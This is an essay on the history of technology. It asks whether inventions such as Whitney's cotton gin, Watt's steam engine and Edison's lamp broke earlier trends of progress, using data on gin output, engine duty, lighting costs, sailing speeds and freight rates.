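Holmes's saws led to a long patent suit. According to the historian Ariel Ron's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, in Commonplace, Whitney's partner, Phineas Miller, argued that the original patent implicitly covered saw teeth, although Whitney had not mentioned them. Miller also told the court that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney. The judge largely agreed and repeated the argument in his decision, and Ron traces much of the popular story to that ruling. The physical evidence is no longer reliable either. Lienhard notes that Whitney's patent burned with the Patent Office in 1836, and that a reconstruction he attributes to Whitney's heirs has Holmes's saw blades in place of the wire teeth.

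Some writers believe that Holmes built his machine before Whitney. According to Hughs and colleagues, Buchele and Mayfield argued in 2016 that Holmes may have obtained a caveat, a notice reserving his claim to an invention, in March 1789. Congress did not pass a federal patent law until 1790, so the caveat would have needed some other authority. The other evidence includes South Carolina folklore, and advertisements and shipping records showing that merchants sold ginned green-seed cotton before Whitney's patent. These records are weak support for Holmes, because roller gins could also clean green-seed cotton. If better evidence supported the 1789 date, the new principle would be at least four years older, and Whitney's contribution to the record of gin performance would be smaller.

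### The reconstructed record

AI Impacts collected claims about how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, many of them from Lakwete's book. Most were second-hand or third-hand reports of unspecified observations in the 1700s. AI Impacts then compared each new credible record with an exponential trend.

The improved Whitney-type gin of about 1795 was 23 years ahead of trend, with roughly thirty years' worth of progress in the seven years since Eve's gin. AI Impacts had no credible output figure for Whitney's original 1793 gin, so it estimated upper and lower bounds. If the original already performed as well as the later ones, it achieved the same thirty years of progress in five years and was 25 years ahead. If it accounted for only half the gain, it was 13 years ahead. The group settled on 10 to 25 years, a moderate discontinuity.

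Whitney's letter suggests that the true figure may be at or below the bottom of that range. The best figures for slightly later gins approach 400 pounds per person per day, several times what his hand-turned machine produced. Much of the rise may therefore have come from other people's improvements and from using horses and water wheels to power the gins.

Two earlier gins, the foot gin, which first appears in the record in 1747, and Eve's gin of 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend. AI Impacts estimates that output had previously grown by about 0.05 percent a year. At that rate, output takes almost 1,400 years to double, so any machine that doubled it within a few decades would count as a discontinuity of more than a thousand years.

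AI Impacts suspects that data are missing, and some evidence supports this. Handy mentions a Louisiana planter named Dubreuil who supposedly built a gin in 1742, but no description of it survives. A water-driven gin was running near Statesburg, South Carolina, by July 1790. Another machine from that area, apparently older and with all the essentials of a modern gin, appeared at an Atlanta exhibition in 1882, but nobody could establish its history. Many such machines may each have contributed part of the eighteenth century's gains.

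In AI Impacts' data, progress sped up to around 4 percent a year, apparently starting with the foot gin in 1747. The group considers its data too sparse to date the change firmly. If the date is even roughly right, progress sped up more than forty years before Whitney's gin.

The estimate for Whitney depends heavily on knowing about these precursors. If a researcher had found only the churka, at 5 pounds a day, and Whitney's gin, at 50, the gin would have looked like a tenfold advance, equal to about 4,600 years of progress at 0.05 percent a year. Textbooks make much the same comparison, usually with hand-picking in place of the churka.

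### What planters wanted from a gin

Pounds per worker per day is a convenient metric, but a planter wanted to produce a dollar's worth of clean cotton as cheaply as possible. Eve's gin looks worse on cost than on output per worker because it was expensive, needed a windmill or water power, and shook so much that the owner had to reinforce the building around it. Output per worker also leaves out the cost of the animals that drove many barrel gins.

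Other omissions make the older machines look better than they were. Foot ginners had to be strong and skilled, and Lakwete describes them as the most valuable men a planter owned or hired. The work could injure them, and barrel gins were more dangerous because nobody could quickly stop the oxen or water wheel that drove them.

Whitney's gin, by contrast, tore the fibres and left them harder to spin, and textile makers complained. But it suited the short-staple cotton that most of the South could grow, and it made cleaning that cotton faster and cheaper. The National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* wrongly calls Whitney's the first gin to clean such cotton. Hughs and colleagues conclude that the cotton Americans ginned on rollers before about 1786 was the fuzzy-seeded kind, and in 2007 they watched a woman in Mali clean fuzzy-seeded cotton with a single roller.

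Planters' choices give some idea of how much better Whitney's saw gin was overall. Whitney and Miller first charged two-fifths of the profit for ginning, payable in cotton, and planters responded by building copies. A Mississippi planter had a copy working by September 1795, made from a traveller's drawings, and by 1800 almost every plantation in the area had a saw gin. Yet the foot gin remained in use until the mid-1860s. AI Impacts takes this mixed record as weak evidence that Whitney's gin was not radically cheaper across all uses, and tentatively doubts that it caused a large discontinuity in cost.

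Growers of Sea Island cotton kept using rollers to preserve its long fibres, so the survival of the foot gin is weak evidence about the cost of cleaning Upland cotton. The persistence of roller gins among Upland growers is better evidence. The economic historian Gavin Wright, quoted at length in *Rest Easy, Mr. Whitney* (elektratig, 2008), describes a transition to saw gins that stretched into the 1820s and required growers, gin makers and textile mills to adapt to one another.

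### Cotton output before and after the gin

The claim that the gin launched American cotton usually rests on two export figures. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* (2020) puts exports at less than 150,000 pounds before the gin and more than 18 million by 1800. On an ordinary graph, such a series looks flat and then rises sharply, because the early values are too small to see. A logarithmic scale shows equal percentage changes as equal steps, so the early growth is visible.

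According to records that Handy reproduces, Liverpool received 900 pounds of American cotton in 1786 and 138,328 pounds in 1792, a roughly 150-fold increase in the six years before the gin. Over the next eight years, the amount rose 130-fold, to 18 million pounds. However, 900 pounds is only a few bags, so the size of the first increase means little. Liverpool's imports were also hardly higher in 1792 than in 1789, so these figures alone could fit a trade that had stalled until Whitney invented the gin.

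Estimates of the whole crop are a better test, because they include cotton that Americans spun at home. Woodbury compiled them in *Tables and Notes on the Cultivation, Manufacture, and Foreign Trade of Cotton* in 1836, when he was Secretary of the Treasury. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Year | US crop, million pounds | Logarithm (base 10) | Average yearly growth since previous row |
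|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 1.5 | 0.18 | |
| 1793 | 5 | 0.70 | 49% |
| 1796 | 10 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 1799 | 20 | 1.30 | 26% |
| 1801 | 48 | 1.68 | 55% |
| 1805 | 70 | 1.85 | 10% |
| 1810 | 85 | 1.93 | 4% |
| 1820 | 160 | 2.20 | 7% |
| 1830 | 350 | 2.54 | 8% |

Whitney patented his gin in March 1794, so it can't have cleaned much of the 1793 crop. Production grew faster in the three years up to that crop than in the six years after it. The burst of growth between 1799 and 1801 could be a delayed effect of the gin, which had reached most plantations by about then, but it could equally reflect high prices. AI Impacts, which looked at similar figures, also found that cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and followed much the same trend afterward.

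Woodbury's early numbers are rough. If the 1790 crop was 2.5 million pounds, estimated annual growth before the gin falls from 49 percent to 26 percent, the same as afterwards. Other published series offer no independent check. Lewis Gray's figures, which appear in Macmillan's *Table 8.2 Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*, and the early years of FRED's *Cotton Crop for United States* both match Woodbury's estimates almost exactly when converted from bales at about 478 pounds each.

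Between 1792 and 1800, cotton exports rose more than a hundredfold, while the estimated crop rose about twelvefold, from 3 million pounds to 35 million. Exports grew faster mostly because Americans went from keeping nearly all their cotton to selling about half of it abroad.

Whitney's gin was unsuitable for Sea Island cotton, so something else must have driven the growth in South Carolina's exports of it. Nippon Foundation's *The Shift from Short-Staple Cotton from the Old World to Long-Staple Cotton* reports that these exports grew from about 90,000 pounds in 1793 to 8.3 million in 1801.

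Growth might have stopped without the gin, so a smooth rise in output does not prove that the gin was unimportant. By a rough estimate, cleaning the 1801 crop at 25 pounds a day per worker would have taken about 6,400 foot ginners working 300 days a year, which the South could probably have managed. The 1830 crop would have taken about 47,000, all doing skilled and exhausting work. Planters could have built more Eve gins instead, or improved them, but the saw gin or something comparable looks much more necessary for the later growth than for the initial growth.

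### Demand, new varieties and slavery

Wright attributes the expansion around 1800 mainly to demand. British inventors had mechanised spinning, and from about 1785 British mills needed far more raw cotton. In 1792 the market lost its largest supplier, the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Prices rose steeply, which made cotton profitable and gave many people a reason to work on gins. On this account, the boom and Whitney's machine each helped to produce the other, and the timing fits the crop figures.

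Cleaning was also only one stage of producing cotton. Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, points out that the gin left two bottlenecks, growing the plants and picking the fibre, which enslaved people did by hand. Olmstead and Rhode measured picking using the records of 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily observations of 6,200 enslaved workers. The average amount a person picked per day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, a gain of 2.3 percent a year with no new machinery.

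Olmstead and Rhode give most of the credit to new varieties of cotton, especially large-bolled plants from Mexico that were easier to pick. Many contemporaries considered these as important as the gin. In a later paper, Olmstead and Rhode date the start of this biological revolution to around 1806. It began too late to explain the growth of the 1790s, but it helps explain how output could keep rising by 6.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1860 while the real price of cotton fell.

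In the popular story, the gin also revived slavery. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that planters used enslaved labour for cotton because they already owned slaves and wanted to replace declining crops such as tobacco and indigo. In his view "cheap cotton did not need slavery", since free farmers could grow it efficiently on any scale. His main evidence is that white farmers moved into cotton after emancipation, and by the 1880s its price in Liverpool had returned to the pre-war level. Francis (2022), in *Cotton and Slavery in Antebellum America*, replies that cotton was too unproductive to attract free workers before the Civil War, so the boom did depend on slavery. Wright's evidence is weaker for the 1790s than for the 1880s, when railroads had opened up previously isolated districts. On either view, the gin alone did not determine who would grow cotton or under what conditions.

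### A new principle in an old trade

Lakwete writes that continuity marked the history of cotton and the gin in America. She argues that roller gins supplied enough fibre of the quality that mills wanted, and that they kept competing with saw gins for decades. The judges who awarded her book the Edelstein Prize in 2004 accepted that ginning had not been the bottleneck described in heroic accounts, but added that the saw gin sped up processing and the short-staple market. Hughs and colleagues, by contrast, write that Whitney's patent was "a completely different concept" rather than another improvement to roller gins, and that it significantly increased capacity.

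The two positions are compatible because Lakwete is describing an industry and the engineers are describing a mechanism. Improving a pair of rollers would never have produced a cylinder of teeth, and Lakwete calls the new gin "as unexpected as it was unprecedented". But a machine can work on a new principle and still perform only moderately better than its best rival, and Eve had already built a gin that fed itself. The majority still used foot gins, and for them Whitney's machine was a cheap replacement that needed less skill. They gained more from it than the large merchants and planters who could afford the most advanced roller gins.

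Roller gins also kept improving after Whitney. In 1840 Fones McCarthy of Alabama patented a gin that held the fibre against a leather-covered roller while a moving knife pushed the seeds away, and Sea Island growers adopted it in place of several older machines and their operators. In 2005 engineers introduced a high-speed roller gin that cleans about as much cotton per unit of width as a modern saw gin.

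## Steam engines before Watt and lighting before Edison

Steam engines became about two and a half times as fuel-efficient in the sixty years before James Watt's engines went on sale in 1776. Artificial light also got cheaper for decades before Thomas Edison tested his electric lamp in 1879. The evidence for both is firmer than for cotton gins, because mine owners counted the coal their engines burned and researchers can still light old lamps and measure their output.

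### The Newcomen engine and its duty

Engineers compared pumping engines by their *duty*, the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel of coal. Watt introduced the measure, and later writers calculated the duty of older engines from their recorded performance. A bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds in some accounts and 94 in others, so differences of about ten percent in duty mean little.

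Thomas Newcomen built the first successful piston steam engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam pulled the pump rod up. The engine wasted fuel because each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it.

Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, describes the steam engine's development as a gradual separation of functions. An early device by the French inventor Denis Papin used a single cylinder as boiler, engine and condenser. Newcomen added a separate boiler, and Watt later added a separate condenser.

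Early Newcomen engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and their operators gradually reduced this to 30 through small improvements, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018). These figures correspond to duties of about 3.7 million and 5.5 million foot-pounds per 84-pound bushel of coal. The second is close to the average of 5.59 million that the engineer John Smeaton found when he surveyed fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769. The best of those engines reached 7.44 million.

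However, Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, thought the engine had hardly improved between about 1720 and Smeaton's work. Cornish engineers had tried new fireplaces, spiral flues and granite boilers, but none saved much coal. Nuvolari's account partly explains the disagreement. After the 1720s, builders mostly looked for cheaper or stronger materials, for example replacing copper boilers and brass cylinders with iron ones. Iron cylinders could also be larger, which made engines more powerful. By 1760, engines were therefore cheaper and stronger than they had been two generations earlier, even if their duty was much the same.

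### Smeaton's experiments

Smeaton built a Newcomen engine for a London waterworks in 1767 and was disappointed with it. He then set up an experimental engine at his home near Leeds and ran 130 tests, changing one factor at a time, as Masterton (2024) recounts in *Smeaton vs Watt*. The factors included the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water jet and the type of coal.

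He used the results to design an engine for Long Benton colliery, near Newcastle. Pole dates it to 1772 and gives its duty as 9.45 million. *John Smeaton*, an entry in Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industry, gives a starting date of 1774 and a duty of 9.1 million. That was about twice the duty of the engine it replaced and 25 percent above the previous best.

Pole could not name any part that Smeaton had invented. The gain came from better proportions. The economic historian Robert Allen (2010) argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that the famous inventions of this period owed less to leaps of imagination than to the hard work of making often banal ideas effective. Smeaton's engine is an excellent example. It was about 17 years ahead of the trend from 1712 to the best engine of 1769, a moderate discontinuity achieved entirely by tuning an old design.

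### Watt's lead over Smeaton

Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold. He patented the idea in 1769, but took years to turn it into a working full-size engine.

Smeaton doubted the reported savings from Watt's engines, so he tested two of them in about 1778. Pole gives their duty as about 18 million for an engine in Birmingham and about 18.5 million for one in Hull. Smeaton concluded that Watt's engines had roughly double the duty of his own. This is unusually good evidence because Smeaton was a skilled experimenter whose own engines competed with Watt's.

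Between Newcomen's 3.7 million in 1712 and Smeaton's 9.45 million in 1772, duty grew by an average of 1.56 percent a year. The exponential formula for years of progress then gives:

ln(18.5 ÷ 9.45) ÷ 0.0156 − 6 ≈ 37 years

Watt's engine was therefore a moderate discontinuity. Using the later date and lower duty for Long Benton raises its lead to 45 years. Smeaton also promised that an engine for the Russian naval base at Kronstadt, which began work in 1777, would reach a duty of 10.6 million. If it did, Watt's lead was only 33 years. If Pole was right about the lack of earlier progress, and the engines of 1720 already matched the 1769 average, the trend was slower and the lead was about 60 years. A straight-line trend from 1712 gives a lead of 88 years.

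The result depends much more on whether the researcher knows about Smeaton. The calculations below all run from Newcomen in 1712 to Watt's 18.5 million in 1778.

| Last engine in the record before Watt | Duty, millions | Watt's lead, years |
|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 37 |
| Best engine in the 1769 survey | 7.44 | 65 |
| Average engine in the 1769 survey | 5.59 | 156 |

Watt's business arrangements encouraged people to overlook Smeaton. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a share of the value of the coal their engines saved. The contracts in Cornwall measured this saving against two old engines at Poldice mine, which had a duty of about 7.04 million and lacked Smeaton's improvements. In a letter to Smeaton that Pole quotes, Watt admitted that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

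On that baseline, Watt nearly tripled the duty of the engines he replaced. Masterton writes that Watt's engine was three times as efficient as Smeaton's, but Smeaton's tests support a factor of two. A factor of three fits the comparison with unimproved engines.

### The Cornish engines

The best engine recorded in Watt's time, at Herland mine in Cornwall, reportedly reached 27 million in 1798. Watt examined it, pronounced it perfect and is supposed to have said that no further improvement could be expected. The figure is less reliable than those from Smeaton's tests. Grace's Guide quotes the Cornish engineer Lean, who found no record that Watt's engines had reached even the 26 million Watt calculated for them.

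For some years, Watt's prediction looked reasonable. Seventeen of his engines in Cornwall averaged a duty of 19.6 million in 1793, and the county's engines averaged 19.5 million in 1813. The best engine that year reached 26.4 million.

The best duty then grew by about 5.7 percent a year between 1813 and 1835, more than three times the rate before Watt. The best engine of 1835 averaged 91.7 million, and the overall average had risen to 48.7 million by 1838.

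Cornish engineers achieved this with high-pressure steam. They let steam into the cylinder for only part of the stroke, then closed the valve so the steam kept pushing the piston as it expanded. This wasted much less of the steam's energy. Cornish mines had a strong reason to save coal because theirs came by sea from Wales.

Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, gives much of the credit to a monthly publication called *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Mine owners began it in 1811 and appointed Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to compile it. It listed the duty, design and operating details of each participating engine, so engineers could see which changes worked and copy them. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Engineers worked on commission and used good results to win their next job.

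Patent records support Nuvolari's view that the Cornish shared their inventions. Cornwall accounted for 9.4 percent of British steam-engine patents from 1698 to 1812, counting those of Arthur Woolf, a Cornishman then working in London. From 1813 to 1852, when Cornish engines led the world, its share was only 0.9 percent. Woolf had patented several inventions in London, but after moving back to Cornwall he did not patent a new valve that was widely useful.

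The effect of the reports is harder to separate from that of high-pressure steam, which spread through the county at around the same time. Expensive coal alone cannot explain the timing, since coal in Cornwall had been expensive throughout Watt's career. Engineers elsewhere in Britain knew about high-pressure steam, but most stayed with Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s, and proposals for similar reports in the textile districts failed.

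Some contemporaries refused to believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the prevailing theory of heat, which was wrong, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish results broke the laws of nature. Engineers had an incentive to exaggerate, but the average for some sixty engines also rose well above Palmer's limit, so a few favorable tests cannot account for the improvement.

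Even within this fast trend, some advances were abrupt. The best engine's duty rose from 45.4 million in 1825 to 76.8 million in 1828, a gain of 69 percent. This was about nine years ahead of the trend since 1813, just short of a moderate discontinuity. Watt's doubling was not much larger in percentage terms, but it was four times as many years ahead of trend because earlier progress was so slow.

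Over the whole period, engineers before, with and after Watt made gains of similar proportions.

| Period | Best duty, millions | Increase | Coal per horsepower-hour, pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Watt, 1712–1772 | 3.7 to 9.45 | 2.6 times | 45 to 18 |
| Watt's engines, 1772–1798 | 9.45 to 27 | 2.9 times | 18 to about 6 |
| Cornish engines, 1798–1835 | 27 to 91.7 | 3.4 times | about 6 to about 2 |

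The last column contains the same information as duty but gives a different impression. Almost two-thirds of the reduction in coal used per horsepower-hour between 1712 and 1835 came before Watt, but more than two-thirds of the increase in duty came after him. Percentages avoid this problem because they are the same whether the ratio is work per unit of coal or coal per unit of work.

### What duty leaves out

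Duty measures how much fuel an engine uses to pump water, but some buyers had other concerns. Early Newcomen engines worked mainly at coal mines, where they could burn coal too broken to sell. In 1779 Smeaton wrote an anonymous letter to a newspaper arguing that Boulton and Watt's royalty would make their engine more expensive than the alternatives. Small users often preferred the pump Thomas Savery had patented in 1698, which was simpler than Newcomen's engine but even less efficient. Nuvolari cites an estimate that Savery's engine was cheaper below about four to six horsepower.

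The duty record's more serious omission is rotary motion. Until the 1780s, steam engines did almost nothing but pump water, as Technics History's *The Steam Revolution* (2021) explains. The piston of a Newcomen engine moved too unevenly to turn a shaft smoothly, so a factory could use the engine only to pump water uphill to drive a waterwheel. Watt's later rotary engines drove machinery directly, so factories no longer needed a river. A mill owner would have considered this a much greater change than a doubling of duty.

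### Nordhaus's history of light

In the 1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out to measure the price of light rather than the prices of candles, oil and electricity. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood over about three hours and measured the firelight with a Minolta light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil.

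Nordhaus expressed efficiency in lumens per watt. A lumen is a unit of light output, and an ordinary candle gives off roughly 12 or 13. The following values come from Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, which reproduces some of his estimates.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle, made from sperm-whale wax | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
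| Town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament lamp, 1990 | 14.2 |

He also calculated how long a person had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what one candle gives in eighty hours. This labour price can be compared across very different societies without converting currencies. It was 58 hours in the Stone Age, mostly spent gathering wood, and about five hours in 1800.

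Light was still a luxury then. Econlife's *The light side of economic growth* (2018) reports that a typical middle-class urban household in 1800 spent about 4 percent of its income on lighting. George Washington calculated that burning one spermaceti candle for five hours a night cost him £8 a year. A modern 60-watt bulb gives as much light in a little over a day as those candles gave in a year.

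Standard price statistics miss most of the later improvement because they track the prices of the things people buy to make light. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that Nordhaus found these prices rose by a factor of three to five from 1800 to 1992. The price per lumen-hour of light fell more than a hundredfold.

### Lamps before Edison

Lighting improved extremely slowly for most of history. In a passage quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), Nordhaus estimates that the first oil lamps were perhaps ten times as efficient as an open fire, an improvement of only 0.0004 percent a year. He told the American broadcaster NPR, in an interview republished by its member station WFDD, that advances stayed very modest until around 1800, when the pace changed enormously.

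Tallow candles, made from animal fat, were still a common source of light in the eighteenth century, but they took a lot of work to make. In 1743 the president of Harvard recorded that his household had spent two days making 78 pounds of them, and six months later they were all gone. Spermaceti candles and whale-oil lamps were better but expensive.

Town gas, made by heating coal, spread through large cities in the first half of the nineteenth century. Gas lamps needed pipes but no wicks or refilling. By 1870 the United States had about 350 gas companies. Kerosene, a lamp fuel introduced around 1850, brought bright and fairly cheap light to homes that gas pipes did not reach.

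Electric light was also decades old before Edison started working on it. Arc lamps, which make light by passing a current across a gap between two carbon rods, were lighting some streets and large halls by the late 1870s. They were noisy, flickered and were far too bright for a living room, so inventors wanted to "subdivide" electric light into small lamps. Several tried heating a thin strip of metal or carbon until it glowed, but the material was expensive or soon burned out. Joseph Swan showed a carbon lamp of this kind in Newcastle in early 1879, months before Edison's successful test that October.

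By then a gas lamp gave about 2.4 times as much light per unit of energy as a spermaceti candle. The price of light had fallen even further, because gas and kerosene were also much cheaper fuels than whale products. Nordhaus's labour-price series cannot isolate Edison's effect, because Our World in Data's version has values for 1875 and 1895 but none in between, and gas and kerosene lamps also improved during that interval.

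### A check against British prices

Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson compiled a history of lighting prices in the United Kingdom. Unlike Nordhaus's, it tracks one country over seven centuries. Fouquet's figures, as summarised in Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, show that between 1300 and 2000 fuel became about ten times cheaper and lighting became nearly 1,400 times as efficient, so better lamps lowered the price of lighting far more than cheaper fuel did.

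*Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson's 2006 article, puts the cost of light in 2000 at less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 value. Together, the two results imply that light became only about four times cheaper in the five centuries before 1800, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. Over the next two centuries, the price fell an average of about 4 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the series, but even a twofold error would leave a very large difference between the periods.

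The British prices support Nordhaus's finding that the growth rate changed long before electric lighting reached most homes. Fouquet and Pearson find that light use per person rose 6,500-fold after 1800 while income per person rose 15-fold. Because light also became 3,000 times cheaper, its share of income would have fallen to about a seventh of its former level. Econlife similarly reports a fall from about 4 percent to less than 1 percent in American homes.

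The agreement between the two histories is reassuring about the broad pattern but is weaker evidence about individual lamps. Fouquet and Pearson followed Nordhaus in combining fuel prices with lamp efficiencies, so both histories would share any mistake about how well a particular old lamp worked.

### Edison's lamp against gas

Edison-type lamps look like a large break from the trend in light per watt. If the gas lamp in Nordhaus's figures represents the best of 1880 and the spermaceti candle the best of 1800, efficiency grew by about 1.1 percent a year between those dates, and the filament lamp of 1883 was about 210 years ahead of the trend. That discontinuity would be several times the size of Watt's.

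This calculation is misleading in two ways. It leaves out arc lamps, which generally gave more light per watt than early filament lamps, so Edison's lamp probably did not set an efficiency record among all electric lights. It also measures only efficiency, while the lamp's advantage was a small, steady light that people could use indoors. Data on how long small electric lamps lasted would better test what Edison improved.

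The calculation also counts the energy entering the lamp, not the energy in the coal burned at the power station. The best Cornish engine turned about a tenth of the heat in its coal into useful work. With an equally good engine, and no losses in the generator or wires, a power station would have obtained about 0.26 lumens per watt of coal from an 1883 lamp. That is almost the same as the gas lamp's 0.25, although gasworks also lost energy in making the gas. The tenfold advance at the lamp therefore largely disappears when the calculation includes the whole system.

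Electricity companies had to pay for generators, cables and replacement lamps as well as fuel, so Edison's first lamps probably did not give much cheaper light than gas. What consumers bought supports this. Hannah finds in *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900* that electricity was still comparatively unimportant for lighting homes everywhere, more than twenty years after Edison's test. Kerosene lamps were the most important modern source of light. Electricity did best in cities where incompetent regulation of gas companies made it profitable.

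Some households chose electricity even when it cost more, because it had no flame, smoke or smell and did not use up the air in a room. Lumens per watt and price per lumen-hour do not measure these advantages. Gas lighting also improved in response to competition. The Welsbach mantle, a fabric mesh coated with metal oxides that glows brightly in a gas flame, made gas lamps much more efficient. In 1900, Paris and London, the best-lit cities in the world, still favoured gas.

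## Sailing ships, coaches and gliders before steam and powered flight

Sailing ships and stagecoaches were getting faster before steam replaced them. British ocean-going ships became roughly a third faster between 1750 and 1830, and English stagecoaches doubled their speed between the early 1700s and the early 1800s. Glider pilots also flew farther in the 1890s than in earlier decades, but Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled flight in an engine-powered aeroplane in 1903. Whether the Wrights broke a trend therefore depends on whether a researcher measures distance flown or controlled, powered flight.

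### Sailing speed in the logbooks

For decades, most economic historians thought that ships hardly improved between the Dutch cargo ships of the sixteenth century and the iron steamships of the nineteenth. They inferred this from freight prices and voyage lengths, which also depend on crews, cargoes, weather and time in port.

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017), in *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830*, measured the speed of sailing ships directly, using CLIWOC, a database that climate researchers had compiled from more than 280,000 daily logbook entries to reconstruct past weather at sea. Each entry gives the ship's position and the wind, so the change in position from one day to the next shows how fast the ship sailed in that wind.

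Officers described the wind in phrases such as "gentle trade wind", which the compilers converted to the Beaufort scale, which grades wind by number. Kelly and Ó Gráda then estimated the trend separately for each wind strength. They adjusted for the angle of the wind, the ship's tonnage and position, the month, and wartime, when ships sailed in slower convoys. They dropped records from calm days, gales and coastal waters, and those with implausible speeds. This left 11,988 days of sailing by East India Company ships and 19,717 by Royal Navy ships.

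For Company ships in a fresh breeze, Force 5 on the Beaufort scale, the result was approximately:

speed in knots = 4.5 + 0.017 × (year − 1750)

That is a rise from 4.5 knots in 1750 to 5.9 in 1829, or about a third. Speeds at Force 4 rose by nearly as much, from 3.4 knots to 4.4, and the Navy's gains were similar. This progress was slow, at about 0.35 percent a year, compared with 1.56 percent for the fuel efficiency of steam engines before Watt.

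### Whether copper caused a jump

The best-known improvement of the period was copper sheathing. From the 1750s the Admiralty experimented with covering hulls in copper plates, which slowly dissolved and poisoned the weeds and barnacles that would otherwise slow the ship. If copper was the main cause of the gain in speed, speeds should have jumped in the 1780s, when most of the fleet received it.

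Kelly and Ó Gráda changed their view of how much copper sheathing increased sailing speeds more than once. In *Speed under Sail, 1750-1850* (2014), they attributed about a third of the improvement after 1780 to copper. In the 2017 version they doubted that it mattered much, because speeds rose steadily without a jump and did not improve in light winds, where they argued a smoother hull should help most. In *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (2018), they put the total gain in speed for Company ships at about 50% and credited copper with a jump in the 1780s. The published article, *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750–1830)* (2019), also attributes the gain in the 1780s to copper, and later gains to other improvements.

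The change of method probably explains part of the difference. For each wind strength, the 2017 regressions fitted one straight line to the whole period, which spreads any jump over eighty years. The 2018 estimates used a random forest, a statistical method that does not assume a straight line. The argument from light winds was also weaker than it looked, because in the 2017 estimates Navy ships sped up from about 1.1 knots to 1.8 in those winds, although Company ships did not gain.

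The later view is therefore more convincing, and it implies a moderate discontinuity. On the 2014 figures, copper made ships about 11 percent faster and other improvements afterwards added about 0.37 percent a year, so copper was equivalent to about 28 years of progress at that pace. A proper measurement would use the pace before 1780, but versions of the study differ on whether ships were improving then.

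The remaining gains came from many small changes to sails, rigging and hulls. A large wooden hull bends in heavy seas, leaks and loses speed. Gabriel Snodgrass, the East India Company's chief ship designer, used thicker planks, iron brackets, diagonal braces and a single flat deck to make hulls stiffer and more watertight. Captains could then safely set more sail in a strong wind. The Navy adopted these methods after 1803, when wartime timber shortages forced it to build with shorter planks.

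### Faster ships on some routes only

Progress depended heavily on who owned the ships. According to the 2017 study, the Dutch East India Company's voyages to Asia became only about 10 percent shorter between 1595 and 1795, and about 6 percent of the people on board still died on a typical outward voyage. Someone with only the Dutch records would conclude that sailing ships had stagnated for two centuries.

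The British Post Office's mail ships to New York also improved slowly. Their crossings in the slower direction averaged about 59 days in 1755 and shortened by roughly one day per decade, which puts the trend at about 52 days in 1825. American packets, privately owned ships that carried passengers and freight between New York and Liverpool from 1819, averaged 38 days in the 1820s. At the Post Office's rate of improvement, that 14-day gain would have taken about 130 years.

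Better ships were only part of the reason for this apparently large discontinuity. The American captains usually owned a share of their ship and depended on a reputation for speed, so they drove their ships hard. Many Post Office captains were more interested in smuggling. The comparison is also inexact because the two services used different British ports. In the faster direction, the American ships were only about 20 years ahead of the trend.

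### North and Harley on ocean freight

Freight prices reflect what merchants cared about better than speed does, but economic historians disagree about whether they show any progress. In 1968 Douglass North found that the cost of ocean freight had fallen from 1600 to 1850, long before steamships carried much cargo. He credited organisation and safer seas, concluding in a passage that VoxEU quotes that the decline of piracy and the growth of markets "shared honours as primary factors". With fewer pirates, ships could sail with smaller crews. With larger markets, they spent less time waiting in port and were more likely to find a cargo for the return voyage.

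Harley (1988), in *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913*, rejected this account because American cotton dominated North's price index, and exporters had learned to pack cotton more tightly. Cotton is light, so it fills a ship's hold long before it reaches the weight the ship can carry. If exporters squeeze twice as much into the same space, the price of shipping a pound can fall by half without any change in the ship, the crew or the voyage. British rates, which cotton affected less, fell only modestly before 1850 and then rapidly as metal steamships came into use. Harley therefore revived the view that mechanical invention was the main cause of falling freight rates.

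North and Harley disagreed about when freight became cheaper, but neither thought that better sailing ships had made much difference. Kelly and Ó Gráda's data on ship speeds cast doubt on that view but are compatible with Harley's prices. The Navy and the East India Company could afford fast, strongly built ships, whereas merchants on the competitive Atlantic routes wanted cheap ones, so the best ships could improve a good deal while ordinary cargo ships changed little.

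Safer seas and better technology are also harder to separate than North's account suggests. In *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar found that shipping losses and insurance rates on ocean routes almost halved between the 1780s and the 1820s. They credit better shipbuilding and navigation, including copper, iron reinforcement and flat decks. Even if navies dealt with the pirates, better shipbuilding also made voyages safer by making storms less dangerous.

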